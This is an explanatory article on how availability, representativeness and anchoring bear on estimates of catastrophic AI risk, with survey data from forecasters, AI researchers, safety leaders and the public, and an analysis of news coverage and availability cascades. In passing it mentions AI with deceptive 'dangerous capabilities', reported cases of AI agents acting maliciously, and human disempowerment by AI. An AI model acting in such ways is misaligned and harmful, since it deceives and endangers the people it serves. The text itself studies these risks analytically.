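# Availability, representativeness and expert calibration in judgements of catastrophic AI risk

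## How mental shortcuts affect probability judgements

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Informed people disagree widely about how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause one, and no record of past cases can settle who is closer, because none has ever happened. Many of those who disagree attribute the other side's estimate to a known flaw in human judgement. They most often blame availability, which is judging how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, and representativeness, which is judging it by its resemblance to a typical case or a plausible story. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described both in the early 1970s.

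Some writers attribute the fear of AI catastrophe to bias. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a 2018 newspaper essay on doomsday predictions, argues that people are poor at judging small probabilities and instead imagine scenarios, so the ones that are easy to imagine seem likely. In his account, this availability effect inflates probability estimates, as does the respect that commentators gain by sounding grave. He puts annihilation by AI in the same class as the Y2K bug, the date fault that was expected to cripple the world's computers on 1 January 2000 but did very little. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in an AI newsletter, similarly attributes well-informed people's extinction warnings to science fiction and the incentives for doomsaying.

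Others think bias keeps people calm about catastrophic AI risk. In its essay *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, blames denial and normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual despite serious threats. It also blames availability, arguing that people find an extinction hard to believe in because nobody can remember one. The essay quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who said he took so long to worry because it is hard "in terms of your ego" to accept that decades of your own work might be dangerous.

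Critics use availability to explain both why estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too high and why they are too low. Because it can bias estimates in either direction, citing it does little to settle which complaint is right.

### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer but errs in predictable ways, and these predictable errors are called biases. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) compares heuristics and their biases to how people judge distance by eye. People judge how far away a hill is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity because more distant things look hazier, but it leads people to overestimate the distance in mist and underestimate it on a very clear day.

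Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an earlier conference version of the article, argued that people rarely notice when they are using a mental shortcut and cannot switch it off, though they can learn when to correct for it. Even experts with extensive training in statistics make some of the same mistakes when they think intuitively. Tversky and Kahneman also distinguished these errors from wishful thinking and other effects of motive. By that standard, Bengio's explanation and most of what PauseAI calls denial are about motivated reasoning, not heuristics.

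### Availability and the letter R

Someone using availability might estimate the local divorce rate by recalling divorces among friends. This works reasonably well, because frequent events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. A driver who has just passed an overturned car feels for a while that accidents are more likely, though the actual risk has not changed.

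Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, first tested whether people can judge how easily examples will come to mind. They gave subjects seven seconds to guess how many words they could build in two minutes from a grid of nine letters. Across sixteen problems, the average guess correlated 0.96 with the average number of words subjects built.

In a study that most textbooks repeat, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words with at least three letters. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for every letter was that it appears twice as often in first place. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people search their memories for examples,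 think of words that start with R, such as "road", sooner than words with R in third place, such as "car", and take the ease of the search as a sign of frequency.

That account is less secure than its fame suggests. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, took up an objection that Lopes and Oden raised in 1991. Twelve of the twenty English consonants are more common in first place than in third, so the five in the original study, which are more common in third, are unusual. Someone who knew only the general pattern would get all five wrong even without relying on ease of recall. Sedlmeier and his colleagues ran new studies in German, using a wider set of letters that included vowels, and asked about first and second place. They also measured ease of recall directly by having volunteers produce words under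 time pressure. By that measure, no letter should have seemed more common in second place. But people's judgements followed the real rank order fairly closely, although they overestimated low values and underestimated high ones.

The original error has been replicated. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the letter study, from 2016, in which about 2,900 participants favoured first place by half a standard deviation. But replicating the error cannot show that ease of recall causes it.

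In another demonstration, which does not depend on the choice of letters, subjects heard a list of well-known men and women and wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names had more names on the list. People also judge the probability of events they have never experienced by how easily they can imagine them. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an adventurous expedition. Its planners can make it seem exceedingly dangerous by picturing many mishaps, or grossly underestimate the risk because the real dangers are hard to imagine.

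### Representativeness and base rates

The standard example of representativeness is Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, who might be a farmer, salesman, pilot, librarian or physician. People rank these occupations by how well Steve fits the stereotype of each, so they rank librarian high. This ignores the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of comparable cases. There are many more farmers than librarians, so a man like Steve may well be a farmer. The set of past cases that someone chooses as comparable is called the reference class, and it is easy to choose for Steve but not for an event without precedent.

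A base rate can make a large difference to a probability. Suppose a personality sketch fits 60% of engineers and 20% of lawyers. In a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, it fits 42 engineers and 6 lawyers, so someone it fits has a 42/48, or 87.5%, probability of being an engineer. In a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, it fits 18 engineers and 14 lawyers, so the probability drops to 18/32, or about 56%, even though the sketch is equally good evidence in both groups.

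Tversky and Kahneman gave subjects short personality sketches and asked how probable it was that each described an engineer. Subjects gave essentially the same answers whether they were told that the group of 100 included 70 engineers or 30. Without a sketch, they used the proportions correctly. When given a deliberately uninformative sketch (a man called Dick, married, able, popular with his colleagues), they answered 50% whichever group they thought he came from. Later work has qualified the finding. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in a review of research on human biases for people working in AI safety, note that subjects tend to give base rates some weight, but too little, and that the weight depends on how trustworthy the figures seem. Judging by resemblance also helps to produce the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone.

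The third heuristic in the original programme is anchoring, in which a number or scale seen beforehand pulls a later estimate towards it. A buyer who knows the asking price of a house, for example, tends to value the house near that price. In the best-known experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for subjects who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although they knew the number was irrelevant.

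### Scoring a forecaster

These experiments work because the experimenter knows the right answer. With forecasts, the right answer comes later, if at all, and one outcome is seldom enough to judge a forecast. If an event given a 10% chance happens, the forecast may have been bad or just unlucky. Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions.

People are well calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often events happen, so that events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. People are often poorly calibrated. Tversky and Kahneman surveyed studies in which subjects gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. In most of these studies, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time, compared with 2% for a calibrated judge.

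The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here is an invented forecaster with five resolved forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on Saturday | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Home team wins | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Train arrives late | 0.70 | 0 | 0.49 |
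| Snow on Sunday | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Power cut this week | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.69, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.138. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Two of the three events given 70% happened (67%), and neither of the two given 10% did, which is as close to perfect calibration as groups this small allow.

Good calibration does not guarantee a good Brier score. A second forecaster who gave all five events a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated, since two of the five happened, but would score 0.24 because the forecasts do not distinguish the events that happened from those that did not.

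Neither measure helps much in judging forecasts of a single rare event. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by some date and another gives it 1%. If the date passes without a catastrophe, they score 0.01 and 0.0001, where lower is better. The 1% forecast gets the better score even if 10% was the better estimate.

### What a bias explanation has to show

A biased process can reach a true conclusion. In the German text collection that Sedlmeier and colleagues used, when G is one of the first two letters of a word, it comes first 98.9% of the time. Someone who judges only by ease of recall will say that G mostly comes first and will be right, though the same method fails for C. A sound process can also reach a wrong answer. In the engineer example, someone who correctly calculates an 87.5% chance that the person is an engineer, and bets on it, will be wrong one time in eight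 because the person is a lawyer.

Explaining why someone does or does not believe in an AI catastrophe is therefore not, by itself, evidence about whether one is coming. Pinker acknowledges this when he writes that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Part of his case against AI annihilation is that intelligence need not bring a will to dominate, and that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful system would not give it control of the world without testing it first. Whether those claims are true does not depend on whether the people who worry about AI are biased.

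A bias explanation can still do something useful, which is to say why an estimate is higher or lower than the evidence warrants, or why two groups with similar evidence differ. For that it has to pass four tests:

1. The bias operates. These people, answering this question, really do rely on the shortcut. An effect among students judging consonants is a reason to look for it, no more.
2. It has a known direction. Vivid films might raise an estimate, while the lack of any remembered extinction might lower it, and someone has to establish which effect is larger.
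3. It is large enough. If a bias doubles people's estimates, it cannot account for a hundredfold gap.
4. It affects one group more than another. If AI researchers and professional forecasters have all seen the same films, and the films moved them equally, the films do not explain why they disagree.

### How writers have applied the programme to AI

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky applied the heuristics and biases programme to global catastrophes in general, and later writers on AI have mostly added to his list of biases. Many bias experiments gave weaker results, or none, when psychologists repeated them, but some biases that bear on AI developers have a better record. Presson and Benassi's 1996 meta-analysis covered 53 experiments on the illusion of control, people's inflated expectation that they will succeed. Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis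 covered 208 on the mere-exposure effect, a growing liking for whatever one keeps encountering. There is also a large literature on optimism bias, the belief that one runs less risk than one's peers. All three would lead developers to think their own system safer than it is. There is good evidence for the direction of these effects but little about anything else, including their strength in developers, which laboratory experiments on other subjects cannot establish.

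Davies and Roy-Stang discuss about twenty biases and show that most could either raise or lower people's estimates of AI risk. A film about killer robots may make AI seem more dangerous, and a film about benevolent machines less so. Headlines about extinction can persuade through repetition, and so can a company's assurances that its products are safe. A policymaker who thinks of AI as the free version of ChatGPT may miss the risks of quite different systems. To illustrate anchoring, Davies and Roy-Stang describe a person who is asked whether human-level AI will arrive before 2050 and then guesses 2081, but who might have said 2200 without the prompt.

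The dates in that example are made up, and the paper is a literature review with no new experiments. It covers biases that seemed relevant, except those for which weaker evidence or no meaningful example was found. For many of these biases, it proposes a study. One would show people real or fake headlines putting the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10 or at 1 in 10,000, then measure how positive or negative they feel about AI, how much they trust the direction it is taking, and whether they would donate to safety research. This would be a fair test of whether headlines change attitudes, but it would not measure how much they change anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because participants would not be asked for one.

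## What the public, researchers and forecasters estimate

Published estimates of catastrophic AI risk run from well under 1% to about 50%. Respondents answered different questions in different years, so the table gives the outcome and deadline beside each result. The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the average. XPT is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters forecast and debated threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists whose forecasts were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions.

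| Group | Date | Sample | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the XPT | June to October 2022 | About half of 169 participants | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Experts on AI in the XPT | June to October 2022 | Part of the other half | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| College graduates | Published 2023 | Separate survey by the XPT's organisers | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 2% |
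| AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 respondents | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| US adults | October 2025 | 1,770 | AI destroys humanity | None given | 53% of people call it somewhat or very likely |
| Panel of AI experts | Late 2025 | 272 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from AI's "dangerous capabilities" | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
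| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Published March 2026 | Self-selected | Nearly the same as for the AI researchers | None | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

### Who took part in the XPT

The XPT gives the cleanest comparison between groups because everyone forecast the same outcome in the same months. The median AI expert gave extinction a probability about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did, and a difference in date or definition cannot explain that gap.

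The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Participants also forecast the total risk from all causes, with a catastrophe defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

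In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that months of debate changed neither group's views much. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the gap on AI may come from a difference in general outlook.

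The experts were volunteers, and the organisers warned against treating them as representative of their fields. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI extinction is common in that movement. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute announcement also pointed to dropout rates of 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. One reader, who had no personality data to test the idea, suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, the experts' median estimate is higher than their fields' would be.

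The college graduates' median of 2% falls between the other two, although their answers depended heavily on the format of the question.

### AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of people who publish technical work on AI. In October 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from six leading publication venues. It counted 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. About half of the respondents gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5%. The rest answered one of two variants of the question, one of which had a median of 10%.

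Critics suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction.

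That is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean, which a small number of very worried respondents could raise. 85% of the researchers who received the invitation did not take part, so their views can only be inferred. AI Impacts compared some of their characteristics with those of respondents. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, but those who did gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. These two biases would push the result in opposite directions, and neither looks large.

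The bigger limitation now is the survey's age, since respondents took it before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its 2025 FAQ still listed those results as "coming soon".

Newer surveys of researchers do not fill the gap. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of more than 4,000 researchers and criticises the practice of asking for probabilities of catastrophe. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarises the same survey and concludes that most researchers are not focused on existential threats. This is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a researcher may hold that estimate and still spend more time worrying about misinformation, which is already here.

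The data are also older than the publication date suggests. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) dates the fieldwork to summer 2024, less than a year after the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, puts the response rate at 4% and notes that the team excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a more recent survey in November 2026. More than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. This result measures policy preferences and cannot be converted into a probability. One person may want a slowdown because of a 2% risk of extinction, while another accepts a 10% risk for the sake of the benefits. The same problem arises with the Institute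 for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a report on a survey of American national security professionals. Most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. Those with a very low tolerance could give this answer while thinking a catastrophe quite improbable.

### People who work on the risk

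Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, gave the highest estimates of any professional group in the table. In February 2026 the organisers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25%, five times the researchers' median in 2023.

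Selection explains at least part of this. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and the organisers invited people from some schools of thought more than others. One participant in the online discussion guessed that the invited cluster represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The estimate could still be right, because people may also come to see a danger by studying it. The survey cannot show which respondents became worried through their work and which chose it because they were already worried.

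Self-selection can be just as strong in the audience of a talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers on nearly the same question. The audience chose from ranges of probabilities while the researchers typed in a number, and the organisers had added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded". More than two years of AI progress also separated the surveys. Even so, an interest in the subject strong enough to bring someone to a talk seems to go with a very high estimate, whether or not the person works on AI.

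### What "destroy humanity" measures

Polls of the general public seem to show much more alarm than any of the expert surveys. In October 2025, YouGov, polling for Yahoo News, asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said somewhat or very likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another majority in September 2026.

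The 53% is a share of people, so it cannot be compared directly with the researchers' 5% probability. YouGov did not require respondents to give a probability. Their average estimate could be quite low if everyone who answered "somewhat likely" had a 10% chance in mind, or high if they meant 60%.

The phrase "destroy humanity" is also vague, since it might mean the death of every human, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of whatever makes life worth living. In the same poll, 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. So at least one respondent in ten thought this was likely but did not think AI was likely to destroy humanity.

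The more exact questions differ too. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so the probability of an existential catastrophe must be at least as high as the probability of extinction. A later deadline can only raise the number, and so can counting more causes. One person could consistently give these four answers:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
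| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 6% |
| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time | 8% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time, from any cause | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the difference matters for real respondents. At the 2026 summit, one leader put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another expected most of the risk to come from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war. A third did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of human no longer existed. The leaders' question did not mention AI, whereas the AI researchers were asked only about AI and given no deadline. The fivefold gap between the two groups is therefore a rough figure.

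### Catastrophes short of extinction

"Catastrophic" can refer to far smaller harms still. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, using three rounds of the Delphi method in late 2025. In this method, experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers and may then revise their own.

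The experts spread their probability over five levels of severity for the next five years. Assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The average was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, and 16.6% for competition between developers. Even with practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

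These figures can't be compared directly with a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, because the top level of severity began at one million deaths, about one person in 8,000. A catastrophe as the XPT defined it would kill about 800 million people. An event could also reach the top level by causing a loss of more than $100 billion, as Hurricane Katrina did in 2005, or very serious harm to something less tangible, such as democracy. Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is absurd could still reasonably expect a cyberattack to do $100 billion of damage by 2030.

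Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different harms when they answered. A lasting authoritarian regime, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 24 probabilities also cannot be added to get a total, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps a terrorist make a bioweapon fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The study is more useful for ranking the risks than for estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe.

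### Medians, means and the spread within groups

The researchers' mean in 2023 was more than three times their median. A hypothetical group of ten people would produce the same two figures if they answered 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 65%. The median is 5% because the two middle answers are both 5%. The mean is 16.2% because the answers add up to 162, and the two highest account for 115 of that total.

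If the most worried person raised their estimate from 65% to 95%, the mean would rise to 19.2% and the median would not change. If the least worried person lowered theirs from 1% to one in a million, a ten-thousandfold drop, the mean would fall by only 0.1 of a percentage point. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so when most answers are low, the few high ones dominate the mean.

The median, 5%, describes a typical member of the group. The mean, 16%, is the probability you would reach by giving every member's opinion equal weight, including the opinions of the most worried. Neither is the correct summary, and a writer can make researchers sound more or less worried by choosing which one to quote.

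Respondents in both groups disagreed widely. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Answers from the summit's 59 leaders ranged from 5%, the same as the median AI researcher's answer, to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine leaders said 70% or more.

The XPT had the widest spread. Seven participants gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. Among the remaining experts and superforecasters combined, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, almost 400,000 times higher. People probably can't distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100,000 risk of something that has never happened, so the ratio should not be taken too literally. But the 37% exceeds even the median estimate of the summit's leaders. Group membership is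 a fairly weak predictor of a person's estimate.

### Which gaps need explaining

The estimates of the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters differ by a factor of eight, or 2.6 percentage points. Those of the AI researchers of 2023 and the safety leaders of 2026 differ by a factor of five, or 20 percentage points. The first gap is larger as a ratio but smaller in percentage points, and an explanation of one gap may not apply to the other.

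Whether the public's estimate looks high or low depends on the comparison group. The college graduates' estimate of 2% was lower than that of the experts on AI, but about five times the superforecasters'. One would expect the graduates to give a higher number than the experts if vivid stories frightened lay people while expertise kept specialists sober. The graduates' estimate was also below the AI researchers' 5%, but the researchers were estimating a broader outcome with no deadline. The Yahoo News poll cannot be ranked against these estimates because it does not give a probability.

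People may also differ about the danger because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Someone who doubts that it will become much more capable has less reason to fear that it will overpower humanity, and could give a low estimate without being biased about the danger.

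## News coverage and vivid examples

People who attribute fear of AI to availability usually have news coverage and films in mind. Their explanation is that journalists cover some dangers far more than others, and readers remember the stories. When someone later asks how likely one of the heavily covered dangers is, examples come to mind quickly, and readers take this ease as a sign that the danger is probable.

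The explanation fails if any of these steps fails. Readers may forget the stories, or they may remember them well but discount them because they know that journalists write about unusual events. Psychologists have mostly tested the steps on causes of death, because people's estimates can be checked against official statistics.

### Judging causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death in the United States. They showed the pairs to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they regarded as some of the best-informed people in town. Participants picked the more common cause in each pair and estimated how many times more common it was.

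The students and League members could generally tell which of two causes killed more people when one killed at least twice as many as the other, but some of their mistakes were large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members picked stroke. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most students picked tornadoes.

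In another experiment, 74 students estimated the number of deaths from each cause. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. One group's average estimate was 379 deaths a year from botulism, which killed about two people, and 25,900 from heart disease, which killed about 738,000. The students' estimates for floods, tornadoes, homicide, car accidents and cancer were high compared with those for equally common causes, while their estimates for diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis were low. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate sensational causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones. Lightning does not fit this pattern well, since it is dramatic but the students' estimates for it were relatively low.

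The researchers went through 184 days of a local newspaper to see whether the news might be responsible. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them about 15 times the space. It reported no deaths from diabetes, which killed about 39,000 Americans a year.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two members of the same team, published a fuller study of newspapers in 1979. Their main result is quoted on *Charting Death*, a website that compares causes of death with news coverage. Newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long as those about deaths from disease and accidents. The quoted passage also says that disease killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide. That looks like a mistake, because the death rates in the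 1978 study give a ratio of about 92 to 1, but the imbalance in coverage is very large with either ratio.

This imbalance in news coverage has also lasted. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* compares American deaths from fourteen causes with reporting by major newspapers from 1999 to 2020, and finds far more coverage of sensational risks than of chronic illness. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* reports the same imbalance in 2025, with too much coverage of homicide and too little of cancer.

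The first step of the explanation is therefore secure, but the evidence for the rest is weaker. In the 1978 study, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper correlated at nearly 0.6 with the students' errors, so students tended to overestimate the causes with the most coverage. But journalists and students may simply have found the same deaths striking. The estimates themselves correlated more strongly with whether people knew someone who had died from a cause (about 0.9) than with newspaper reports (about 0.55).

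Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. They told 30 students that publicity and vivid memories could distort their judgement and asked them to avoid this. These students did no better than a control group. In a second attempt, participants saw earlier students' answers to 19 badly misjudged pairs and tried to improve on them. Those who received the warning got closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who did not. Perhaps people cannot correct for availability even when they know about it, or publicity may not have been the main cause of the errors.

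### Newspapers or acquaintances

*Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) tested two explanations of how people in Germany judge the frequency of a cause of death. If news coverage drives these judgements, the number of stories about the cause should predict them. If people instead think of those they have known, the number of deaths from it that they can recall among acquaintances should predict them better.

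The researchers asked 40 people to write down how many deaths from each cause they could recall among family, friends and acquaintances. To measure coverage, they counted phrases such as "died from breast cancer" in an archive of more than a billion words. They then used the counts to predict what share of a new group would judge one cause more common than another. For example, if people recalled 30 deaths from one cause and 10 from another, the first would account for 30 of the 40 deaths, so about 75% of the new group should judge it more common.

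When 45 students judged the original 106 pairs, recall of cases among their acquaintances predicted their choices better than newspaper counts did. Recall was also the better predictor for a set of infectious diseases, but newspaper counts were better for types of cancer.

A third account did about as well as recall. It assumes that people keep a roughly accurate record of how often things happen, and that their estimates drift a little towards the average. Without relying on availability, this would explain why they overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. The deaths people recalled followed the true frequencies fairly closely, so the two accounts made similar predictions. The study is better evidence against the influence of newspapers than for availability of any kind.

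Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data with two later datasets, one German and one Swiss. He classed 22 of the causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the 1978 data. Across all three datasets, the results were about seven times more probable if drama had no effect on people's errors than if it had one. Deaths among acquaintances predicted people's judgements in every dataset, but media coverage predicted them only in the 1978 data.

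These are small studies, with 74, 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur helped run the two later ones. However, he found eight datasets from other researchers who had collected judgements without measuring coverage, and most of those showed no overestimation of dramatic deaths either. His analysis concerns how people rank causes of death by frequency. Coverage might still affect how much they worry about a danger or dread it.

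The best-known evidence that news coverage distorts people's sense of risk is much weaker than its reputation suggests. People seem able to set aside what they know only from the media when they can think of real deaths among their acquaintances. It is unclear how far this carries over to AI, because nobody has an acquaintance who died in an AI takeover. Someone judging that risk might rely on news and films because they have nothing better, or might discount them as usual and have little else to go on.

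### Availability cascades

News can also reach people through the reactions of others. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "availability cascade" for a process in which public alarm about a danger produces more alarm. A few people express alarm, and others who know little about the subject take it as evidence. Some who have doubts keep quiet or join in to avoid seeming foolish or callous. The talk leads to more coverage, which makes the danger easier to bring to mind and persuades more people. Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists and others who deliberately try to set off such a process.

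One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State on the site of a chemical waste dump. In their account, the alarm of the late 1970s went far beyond the evidence that the chemicals had harmed residents, and it helped bring about an expensive national clean-up programme. Calm can spread in the same way, when people dismiss a danger because everyone around them does.

A cascade can form among sensible people, because it is often reasonable to learn from other people's opinions. It is a mistake, though, to treat a hundred people who all heard the same warning as a hundred independent judges of it.

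### The warnings of September 2026

A burst of coverage in September 2026 provided something close to a test. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied within about a day. According to SmarterArticles, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at "more than ten per cent".

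News organisations around the world picked up the story. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, listed other people's estimates. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the risk at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, supported the warning and now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump dismissed the fears.

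Christiano and Hubinger had worked on the problem for years, and the resignation may just have given them an occasion to say publicly what they already thought. The sequence still looks like a cascade, with one person's alarm followed by other people's alarm and more coverage. The public also had more than opinions to go on, because Scribner pointed to recent cases of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acting maliciously, and such cases are evidence as well as vivid examples.

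The Express Tribune reported that in a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults on 13 to 15 September, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, added that 22% saw a very small risk or none. SmarterArticles concluded that the week's events had raised belief in the danger. It compared the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk with the 53% who, in YouGov's October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, called the destruction of humanity somewhat or very likely.

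The two polls offered different answer options, so they cannot show a rise in worry. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance could call it both a moderate risk and unlikely. The share of worried Americans rose from 53% to 63% if "moderate" counts as worried, but fell from 53% to 37% if only "significant" and "almost certain" count.

To detect a change in opinion, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after. The closest example is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question repeated from March, however, was about everyday life, where 53% expected AI to do them more harm than good, a figure "little changed" in six months. If the September warnings had made people gloomier about AI in general,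 this figure should have risen. It is a weak test of the effect on fears of extinction, because someone can become more afraid of extinction and still find a chatbot as useful as before.

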